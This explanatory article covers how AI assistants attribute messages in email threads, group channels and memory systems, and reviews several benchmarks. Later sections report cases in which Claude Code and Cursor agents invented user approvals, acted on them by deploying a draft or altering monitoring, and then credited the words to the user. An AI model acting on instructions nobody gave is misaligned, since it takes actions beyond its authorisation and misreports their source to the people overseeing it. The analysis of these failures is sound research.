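The recipient fields give a first estimate of what each person knows. After message 4, these are the places where each person could have learned about each development:

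| Person | Priya's request | The budget cut | Lena's request to Omar | Omar's request to Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Made it | Nowhere | Message 3 | Nowhere |
| Tom | Message 1 | Announced it | Quotation in message 4 | Message 4 |
| Lena | Message 1 | Message 2 | Made it | Nowhere |
| Omar | Quotation in message 3 | Nowhere | Message 3 | Made it |
| Nadia | Quotation in message 4 | Nowhere | Quotation in message 4 | Message 4 |

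Neither Priya nor Lena received message 4, so they have reason to believe that Omar is sending the budget. If the budget is late, an assistant that drafts a reminder for Priya would probably address it to Omar. Nadia hasn't heard about the cut, so she might send the old figures. Only Tom has received both pieces of news and could warn her.

The quotations matter as much as the fields here. Omar is not listed as a recipient of message 1, but he has its text because Lena quoted it. If she had deleted the quotation, he would have only her account of what Priya wanted.

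A message's recipient list doesn't prove that anyone read it. Tom may ignore messages he is only copied on, and a spam filter may have caught message 4 before it reached him. An address such as "finance-team" can stand for twenty people. People who aren't visibly listed may also know the news, because they were on Bcc or heard it in person. A reply is better evidence, but Nadia's "I'll do it tomorrow" shows only that she read Omar's note. She may not have scrolled down to Lena's remark about Friday.

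FANToM, the test built on conversations that people leave and rejoin, treats everyone present as having heard what was said. An email assistant can't safely assume that everyone who received a message knows what it says. If Tom was copied, the thread supports saying that he received the message, but saying that he knows its contents would be a guess.

### Tests of email assistants

Models had trouble with roles in email before today's assistants existed. *EmailSum*, a 2021 study of models that summarise email threads, reported that identifying the roles of sender and receiver was one of the main challenges for models at the time.

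*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks. The mailbox contains 65 invented messages inspired by the published emails of Enron, a former energy company, and comes with a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. The model uses software tools to search and move messages, create events and so on. In one task, it must create a "Projects" folder with three subfolders and move the emails about each project into the right one.

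Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an observed failure. A task can fail even when every call runs, because a call can act on the wrong message, or the model can stop too early or never finish. In one failed run, the model used all 15 of its allowed rounds to sort an inbox, duplicated the folders it had already made, and ended by saying it would look for more messages.

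Sonnet passed eight of nine tasks about folders but only two of twelve that involved changing the calendar. None of the benchmark's 16 categories is about who wrote or requested something. The closest task may be calculating what percentage of each sender's messages are unread. To pass, an assistant has to read the From field correctly, but it also has to count, do arithmetic and sort, and one of the automatic checks searches for a literal pattern that a correct answer need not contain. An assistant that credited requests to the wrong people would presumably fail some tasks, but readers can't tell from the pass rate how many failures have that cause.

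EmailBench also provides little evidence about information asymmetry. Every run used the same person's mailbox, even though 30 of the tasks named a different user. It therefore can't show whether a model would treat the budget thread differently when working for Lena, who knows about the cut, than for Omar, who doesn't. For 54 tasks, the mailbox belonged to the wrong person or the model lacked a tool it needed. Excluding these tasks lowered Sonnet's pass rate to 28.3%, so they don't explain the poor results. Singh and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and newer models may do better.

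In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user words the same instruction differently. In one of their three tests, a search program retrieved five relevant emails from a person's inbox, and a model used them to answer a question. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of the 400 original questions correctly.

One hundred of these questions refer to an earlier message. Rewording them turned 1.88% of correct answers into wrong ones, close to the 1.62% for simple questions and well below the 4.26% for questions that required several steps of reasoning. But a program had chosen them by searching for phrases that mention an earlier message, and each answer came from a single email, so a model may not have needed to follow a request from one person to the next. Like EmailBench, the study reports these results by type of question and has no category for attribution.

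Its clearest result is that GPT-5.6 Terra did worse with indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants instead of asking for it. They reduced the model's accuracy on the email questions by 3.2 percentage points, and its success rate in two tests where it had to carry out tasks by 22.4 and 10.7 points. In the first of these two tests, its main error was leaving out necessary actions, while its rate of wrong actions did not change significantly.

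Colleagues often make requests indirectly. When Lena writes "Priya needs it by Friday," she means it as part of her request, though it is worded as a statement. Chen and colleagues reworded only the user's instructions to the assistant, so whether models also overlook hints inside a thread remains to be tested.

Researchers could test attribution directly with pairs of threads like the one Omar forwarded. In one version, Lena quotes Priya's request for the budget. In the other, Priya quotes the same request from Lena, with the other wording changed to match. The researchers could then ask a model who wants the budget, who asked Omar to send it and who mentioned Friday. A model that used the quotations and fields correctly would swap the two names in its answers from one version to the other.

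### Group channels and questions that depend on who asks

In a workplace channel, such as one in Microsoft Teams, people post messages and reply in threads. Every member can usually see all the messages and replies. Someone who joins in June may be able to read what others wrote in March, so the list of members on a given day is a poor guide to who has seen a message.

A channel can also grow too long for a model to read in full, so assistants often rely on a memory system, software that stores information from past conversations and retrieves a small part of it when someone asks a question. The model can answer correctly only if the system finds the right material and preserves enough of it.

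*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on invented workplace channels from technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Each industry has 30,000 messages and between 6 and 18 participants. A program decided who would write next and whether they would start a thread or reply, and GPT-5 wrote each message in that person's style. About a quarter of the replies object to an earlier point, and some teams reverse a decision halfway through a project.

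Every question in the benchmark comes from a particular participant. Yang and colleagues express this by making the asker one of the inputs:

*a* = *f*(*q*, *u*, *M*)

Here *a* is the answer, *q* the question, *u* the person asking and *M* the contents of the memory. In a conversation with one user, *u* never changes, so a system can ignore it. In a group, the same question can have different answers depending on who asks. In "Who do I need to consult?", "I" refers to whoever is asking. "What did we decide about tokens?" may concern units of text when a language researcher asks, and login credentials when a security engineer does.

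The benchmark has six types of question. The table compares three memory systems with BM25, a standard keyword search method that ranks the original messages by the words they share with the question. GPT-5 wrote the answers in every case.

| Type of question | BM25 | Mem0 | HippoRAG | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several messages | 40.1% | 22.0% | 39.6% | 42.3% |
| Facts or decisions that changed | 25.2% | 4.7% | 27.1% | 17.8% |
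| Terms that mean different things to different people | 14.2% | 11.3% | 30.2% | 37.7% |
| Questions about "I" or "my" | 40.8% | 20.4% | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| Dates and times | 54.9% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 54.9% |
| Questions the messages do not answer | 78.0% | 82.6% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Average | 43.2% | 25.7% | 39.7% | 46.0% |

Hindsight had the best average score, but it beat BM25, a plain keyword search, by less than three points. HippoRAG did best on facts that had changed, where Hindsight scored only 17.8%. Building Hindsight's memory cost an average of $32 per industry, while BM25 needed no model to build its index.

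These scores don't measure how often a memory system would fail in an ordinary office, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a basic search-based system had failed to answer, and rewrote easier ones until it failed. The comparison may also understate how well memory systems can perform, because all those that needed a language model to process the messages used GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model. When Chen and colleagues surrounded email questions with irrelevant chatter, accuracy with BM25, a keyword search method, fell by 26 points because it often failed to find the right email.

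Yang and colleagues also checked whether each wrong answer followed a failed search. Depending on the system, 41–79% of questions were answered incorrectly because the system did not retrieve the relevant message, and 7–24% were answered incorrectly even though it did. Most failures therefore occurred before GPT-5 could connect the words with the right person. With the ambiguous terms, however, GPT-5 usually failed to work out that a colleague's wording referred to the same thing as the asker's, even when the system found the relevant message.

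One question shows how a memory system can lose a request. A compliance officer asks which teams need to agree on a project's formatting rules, although he has already posted a message saying that he needs Finance and Data Engineering to agree.

BM25 ranked the officer's message second, and GPT-5 answered correctly. Hindsight had rewritten the message but kept his name beside the request and the two teams, and GPT-5 again answered correctly. Mem0 retrieved three other messages, two of which it had reduced to the name of the project phase, and GPT-5 guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". A-Mem retrieved three posts on the same subject by a data analyst. None named the teams the officer needed, so GPT-5 gave no answer. Yang and colleagues call this "wrong-speaker shadowing", because the system retrieved posts by a colleague who had written more about the subject instead of the message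 from the person asking.

HippoRAG retrieved messages in which two other people listed the teams they wanted to involve. GPT-5 combined the lists and added quality assurance and the owners of the report templates to the two correct teams. In effect, it credited the officer with requests his colleagues had made.

GroupMemBench tests whether a system takes account of who wrote a message and who is asking. None of its six question types covers what a colleague has not been told. Unlike the agents in SOTOPIA-TOM, the assistant does not have to keep any information secret.

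### When a new statement replaces an old one

According to Yang and colleagues, memory systems designed for one user tend to resolve conflicting statements by overwriting the older one. This often makes sense when all the statements come from the same person. If a user gives one home address in May and another in July, the assistant should probably use the July address.

In a group, a later message may come from someone who disagrees with an earlier one. Suppose Tom writes on Monday that the product should launch on 3 June, and Lena writes on Tuesday that it should be 17 June. A system that treats Lena's message as an update will store only "Launch date: 17 June". If Omar then asks whether everyone agrees on the date, nothing in the memory shows that Tom wanted 3 June. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the system deleted that information before Omar asked.

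The memory could record that Tom proposes 3 June and Lena proposes 17 June. If Tom later writes "All right, the 17th," the system can replace his position without changing Lena's. If the team then settles on that date, its decision is a third fact, attributed to the group. The old positions may still matter to someone who asks why the launch moved.

Keeping every statement is not enough either. Yang and colleagues attribute Mem0's score of 4.7% on changed facts to its adding new statements beside obsolete ones instead of overwriting them. A model that retrieves both "3 June" and "17 June" has to determine whether one date replaced the other or two people disagreed. The low scores on changed facts are consistent with either failure. The experiments did not compare otherwise identical systems with and without overwriting, so they don't measure how much damage overwriting does.

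### Storing the source separately from the subject

*SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system for groups that keeps two kinds of record. The first is a complete copy of every message, with its sender, time and channel. The second is a set of short records that a language model writes after reading the messages, each about an individual person or the group as a whole. Records about a person cover facts, opinions and what others have observed about them. Records about the group cover joint decisions, events and habits.

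Each of these short records lists a source, the person who provided the information, and an owner, the person or group the information concerns. If Lena says that Priya needs the budget by Friday, the source is Lena and the owner is Priya. A single "person" field would lose one of them. When one member announces a decision on behalf of everyone, the source is that member and the owner is the group. Every record also links to the messages that support it.

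The system keeps old records when a plan changes. If Tom accepts 17 June, it adds a new record and marks his earlier one as superseded. It retrieves the latest version to answer a question about the current plan, and the whole chain of records to answer one about how the plan changed.

When someone asks a question, the system identifies the people it concerns and searches each person's records separately. If it finds no records for someone, it searches that person's original messages, and if those don't help, it notes that it has no evidence. This should make it harder for a talkative colleague's records to crowd out a quiet one's. The model that writes the answer receives these records and up to ten original messages.

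With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, SpeakerMem-R1 answered 47.9% of GroupMemBench questions correctly, compared with 44.6% for BM25. SpeakerMem-R1 did better on questions about changed facts (33.6% against 23.4%) and ambiguous terms (31.1% against 15.1%). It was worse at recognising when the messages did not contain an answer (73.4% against 89.9%).

SpeakerMem-R1's overall advantage disappeared with GPT-5.6 Luna, where it scored 42.7% and BM25 scored 46.2%. Only its lead on ambiguous terms remained clear. Zheng and colleagues also did not compare it with Hindsight, the best system in the original study. Hindsight's 46.0% came from a different answering model and judge, so SpeakerMem-R1's 47.9% does not show that it is better.

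The researchers also tested the system on three other benchmarks. One of them, SocialMemBench, uses conversations in social groups and scores speaker attribution separately. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SpeakerMem-R1 got 80% of the attribution questions right, or 90% without an optional second search. A-Mem got 80%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the whole conversation got 73.8%. Good records can therefore be more useful for attribution than the full text, at least with this model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference almost disappeared, at 83.8% against 82.5%.

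The system correctly answered only 4.5% of questions that asked for every member's position on an issue, which is what a record of a disagreement should provide. It got 9.1% right without the second search, and the model reading the whole conversation got 18.2%. These scores may understate the systems' ability, because one missing or mistaken position can make the whole answer wrong.

Zheng and colleagues removed some of the records and repeated the tests to find out which records matter. The first row of the table gives whichever result was better, with or without the second search.

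| What the system kept | SocialMemBench | GroupMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 69.2% | 47.9% | 61.9% |
| Original messages and records about people | 65.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% |
| Original messages and records about the group | 63.7% | 41.1% | 54.9% |
| Original messages only | 54.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% |
| Short records only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 38.3% |

The original messages contributed most. On GroupMemBench, removing them lowered the score by almost 15 points, while removing all the short records lowered it by about 6. Records about the group did not help on that benchmark without records about people. None of these tests removed the senders' names or merged the source with the owner, so they do not show how much separating source from owner contributes.

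### Training a model to file records under the right person

Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the records, so that an organisation could run this step on its own computers. The training compares the model's records with reference records and gives credit for a record only if its source, owner and category are all right, however accurate its wording. For example, the model gets no credit for a record that files Lena's proposal of 17 June under Tom.

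The comparison gives each owner *p* a score *F*ₚ between 0 and 1, which falls if the model leaves out records or writes unnecessary ones. The training then combines the scores:

Φ = 0.8 × (mean of all *F*ₚ) + 0.2 × (lowest *F*ₚ)

Suppose the records about Tom and Lena each score 0.9 and those about Priya, who rarely writes, score 0.3. The mean is 0.7, and Φ is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If all three scored 0.7, the mean would stay the same but Φ would rise to 0.70. The second term therefore discourages the model from neglecting quiet members. Other parts of the reward depend on whether the model links updates correctly and whether its records help answer questions.

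The researchers first trained the model to imitate example records, then trained it further with this reward. The second step raised the whole system's accuracy on 305 SocialMemBench questions from 57.4% to 68.2%. That is close to the 71.5% the system reached when the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the records. The test did not separate the effect of scoring by owner from that of the other rewards.

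### When the label is wrong from the start

SpeakerMem-R1 takes the sender of each message from the chat platform. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on a correct member list and correct attribution, and that people who use several names or join and leave the group remain a problem. Workplace channels usually supply reliable names, but a meeting transcript may not. If the transcript attributes a remark to the wrong person, a memory system could store that error for months and repeat it in many answers.

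With email, the system would store all of message 4 under Omar because his name is in the From field. A search for Omar's messages would then return Priya's request and Lena's deadline along with his own note. The model that writes the short records might still separate the three authors, but the stored fields would not help it. Software could first split a forwarded email into its layers and store each with its own sender and recipients, but it would have to rely on the quoted header lines, which vary between mail programs and are easy to edit.

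## An assistant that credits its own words to the user

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, have reported that it wrote instructions to itself and then treated them as the user's. Such a conversation should be easier to track than a forwarded email, which can confuse software because one message contains several people's words. The conversation has only two parties, and the software receives everything the person types.

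Claude Code can edit files, run commands and publish websites. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Gareth Dwyer, 2026), a developer's account of using the program, described two cases in which it credited its own words to him. Dwyer noticed the first on 27 January. He had asked Claude Code to preview an article and list the five worst typos or errors in the draft. It found five real ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again.

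In the other case, Claude Code had failed to find flight prices for some routes and asked whether to run the search again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" It picked out an $875 fare as the best deal and wrote that "I" would check the missing routes manually.

Dwyer added cases from other people in a follow-up that April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). A Reddit user reported that Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an Nvidia processor for AI) and then claimed the user had given that instruction. In another case, Claude asked whether to commit some work (save it to a project's history) and took its own message as the user's approval.

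### What the screenshots can establish

Dwyer published screenshots of both January cases. They are good evidence of what Claude Code displayed, including its claim that he gave the instruction to deploy. They don't prove that he didn't type it, so readers have to take his word for that. There is little reason to doubt him, especially since other users describe the same thing.

The screenshots also don't show how the software labelled each message when it sent the conversation to the model, and the cause of the problem depends on those labels. They don't show how often the problem happens either. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months.

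### Role tags and the harness

Claude Code is a harness, the software that assembles a model's input and carries out the model's actions. To get a response, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, with a role tag labeling each message as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool. In a typical format, one marker opens a message and names the role, and another closes it.

These tags also determine when the model stops. A language model trained only on ordinary text can continue either side of a conversation. Further training teaches a chat model to write the assistant's part and then produce a closing marker. When the marker appears, the harness stops the model and waits for the user. If the model leaves out the marker, it may go on to write the user's next message.

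A user tag does not always mean that a person typed the text. In Anthropic's API, tool results go back to the model in messages with the user role. A harness may also pass on messages from subagents, which are additional model instances working on parts of a task. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code, version 2.1.251 improved these messages, and the harness now identifies the sender to Claude as a worker inside the same session rather than an unrelated Claude session.

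### Two explanations

Dwyer first suggested that the harness had labelled some of the model's internal text as a user message. The model would then have been following the tag correctly when it attributed the text to him, just as someone reading a meeting transcript would attribute George's words to Hana if her name were beside them.

Alternatively, the tags may have been correct and the model confused the roles. In that case, it wrote a sentence that sounded like Dwyer's next message, acted on it, and later read it as his. A summary makes a similar mistake when it credits Hana with a remark that the transcript labels as George's.

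The raw log, meaning the exact text that passed between the harness and the model, should differ between the two:

| What to look for | If the harness mislabelled the text | If the model confused the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Role tag on "Please deploy" when the harness sends the conversation back | User | Assistant |
| When the model could first act on the sentence | In a later response, after the harness sent it back | In the same response |
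| What "that was your message" means | The model read a wrong tag correctly | The model read a correct tag wrongly |

The second row matters because a harness can't mislabel a sentence before the model has finished writing it. If the model wrote "Please deploy" and the command to publish in one uninterrupted response, a wrong tag did not cause the deployment. The harness could still have mislabelled the sentence afterwards, which would explain why the model later attributed it to Dwyer. The log would therefore need to cover both the deployment and the conversation about it.

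A log with the sentence under a user tag would not be enough by itself, because tool results can have that tag too. Investigators would also need a record of what Dwyer typed and the model's earlier output, to check where the sentence first appeared. The session file that Claude Code saves might help, but the harness writes it, so a fault in the harness could affect it too. The request that reached Anthropic's servers would be better evidence.

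The two faults can also combine. A model might imitate a user's message, including its label, and the harness might then fail to mark that label as ordinary text. The next time the harness sends the conversation, the imitation could look like a real message.

### Similar reports from other users

Something similar happened in Cursor, a code editor with its own harness. In May 2026 a user, RYSH233, posted *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it as my input* on the company's forum. Claude Opus 4.7 had offered the user several options, and a message choosing option B appeared that the user had not sent. The assistant responded as if the user had made that choice.

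A Cursor staff member confirmed two faults. The harness was inserting a message that told the model to continue an interrupted response, even when the response was complete. The model was also repeating labels from its input, such as "Human:", and its output could look like a user's message because Cursor had not marked the labels as ordinary text. Together, the two faults created a loop that used up part of the user's paid allowance. Staff later said the first fault had become less common in newer versions, but they were still tracking the second.

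Edward James Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while running unsupervised to monitor the training of other models, sometimes wrote itself messages that began with a "Human" label. Some contained instructions to change how it did the monitoring, and it followed them. Young saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The label suggests that the model caused the error rather than the harness, since a harness that only mistagged existing text would not add the word "Human" to it.

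Another user in the replies to Young described a case from late March. Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update a file, and a message approving both appeared after a notice that a background task had finished. Dwyer's flight search also had a question followed by an invented answer. Answers usually follow questions in the text that models learn from, so a model that asks a question and runs past the end of its turn might well write the answer too.

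Dwyer became less sure of his explanation too. In an update to his April article, he noted that people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. The errors seemed to occur in long conversations, near the limit of how much text the model can take in. A fault in Claude Code's harness could not explain errors in ChatGPT, though each product might have its own fault.

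None of this is a controlled reproduction, in which someone repeats fixed steps and counts how often the error occurs. RYSH233 did not know how to trigger the problem reliably. The reports make the model a likely source of at least some invented messages, but they don't establish the cause of Dwyer's two cases.

### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Dwyer publicly, but in April it investigated complaints that Claude Code's work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter responses. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates the first of these changes to 4 March, so none of them can have caused what Dwyer saw in January.

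Anthropic's public issue tracker has a closer match. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent guide, describes an open issue which reports that the model invented a tool's output "and even a user instruction". The issue links this to cases where Claude Code cancels some of several simultaneous tool calls, or where their results appear to be empty. Its title attributes the problem to the model, but that is the filer's description, not a finding by Anthropic.

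The nearest thing to an acknowledgement is a line in the release notes for a later version of Claude Code. Anthropic changed the notices about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred, to stop Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This fits the case from late March, where the false approval came just after such a notice.

The wording suggests that Anthropic knew Claude could act on approvals nobody had given, but it leaves unclear whether the model or the harness produced them. Anthropic's change to the harness doesn't show which one did, because a clearer notice could also help a model that tends to confuse the roles.

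### Why asking the model does not settle it

When Dwyer asked about the instruction to deploy, the model had no separate record of his keystrokes. It could only answer from the conversation the harness sent it. The expected answer is "that was your message" whether the sentence had a user tag or had an assistant tag that the model misread. The model's confidence therefore isn't evidence for either explanation.

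In the case from late March, the model gave the opposite answer. The user said they had not typed the approval, and Claude agreed that the message was not theirs, although it had appeared to be. Claude may have worked this out from the conversation, or it may have accepted what the user said. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports a related argument that Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, made in a later dispute about Claude. He said that questioning a model about its actions proves nothing, because it almost always apologises after a session goes badly, even if its decision was right.

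If an invented instruction began in the model's own reasoning, the model may also be unable to see where it came from, because harnesses often remove earlier reasoning from the conversation when a new user message arrives. One of the faults that Anthropic fixed in April deleted reasoning on every turn, and Anthropic says that Claude continued to work "increasingly without memory" of why it had chosen its actions.

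Young asked Opus 4.8 whether it could see its reasoning from earlier turns. It first answered that it was uncertain and then, when pressed, that it could not. Young did not trust these answers and suggested that the model might have been telling him what he expected to hear.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

Research on the inside of a Claude model gives some idea of how it distinguishes the two sides of a conversation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. They then recorded Sonnet's activations and derived probes for 171 emotions in four different ways:

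| Where they recorded the activations | Probe for the person's emotion | Probe for the assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The person's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The model represents emotions according to who is speaking, using the same directions for both parties as they take turns. The direction for "the person is excited" during the person's turn was close to the direction for "the assistant is excited" during the assistant's turn. The two probes for whoever was not speaking also resembled each other, but they were nearly at right angles to those for the current speaker. If the model had one representation for the person's emotion and another for the assistant's, each party's two probes would have been similar across turns.

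The researchers then replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names and found the same pattern. It also held when they presented the dialogue as a story the assistant was telling. The arrangement is therefore not specific to users and assistants, and might also apply to speakers in a novel or a meeting, though the dialogues had only two speakers.

Another experiment suggests how the model might keep track of people who are not speaking. The researchers wrote 16 short texts in which two people had different emotions and both were mentioned again later. At a word such as "her", the probe for that person's emotion gave low values in the early layers and higher values in the later ones, apparently because the model had retrieved that person's emotion. This resembles how a lookback retrieves a character's drink, but the researchers measured activations without swapping them, so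 the result does not identify the mechanism.

These findings are about emotions and give little evidence about how a model tracks who wrote a sentence. A direction that means "the present speaker is calm" does not show whether that speaker is the user or the assistant. If a model started writing a user's message in the middle of its own response, the same direction could apply to the imagined user without any sign of a mistake.

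Dwyer's question was also about an earlier message. The emotion representations mostly reflect the text the model is processing or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation that tracked a character's emotion throughout a conversation and found no convincing evidence of one. To work out who wrote "Please deploy", a model would have to retrieve that information from earlier in the conversation, and they did not test whether it can.

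An assistant may credit its own words to the user because they sound like something a user would write. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal representation of who is speaking can follow the style of a text over its role tag, much as some speech models infer the speaker from the words instead of the voice. "That's enough, thanks!" sounds like a user, but nobody has examined a model's activations in Dwyer's cases to see whether this explains them.

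### Checking approval outside the conversation

Dwyer had turned off the prompts that ask for permission before Claude Code acts, and many readers said he had given it too much access. He replied that this missed the point, because limiting what an assistant can do does not correct its mistake about who gave an instruction. He is right, but a permission prompt would have given him a chance to stop the deployment. The harness receives the user's click on the prompt directly, so an invented "Please deploy" in the conversation could not replace it.

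RYSH233 proposed a similar safeguard for Cursor. The assistant would treat only messages sent from the chat box as the user's instructions, and would stop and ask if any other text looked like an instruction from the user. The harness could check whether an instruction came from the user by consulting its own record of what the user sent, provided that record was accurate.

Such checks work best for distinct actions such as publishing a page or deleting a server. In the replies to Young, one commenter worried about a model that invents a user message allowing it to skip a test. The model could then take a shortcut while appearing to follow instructions, and a permission prompt might never appear, because skipping a test can mean not running a command.
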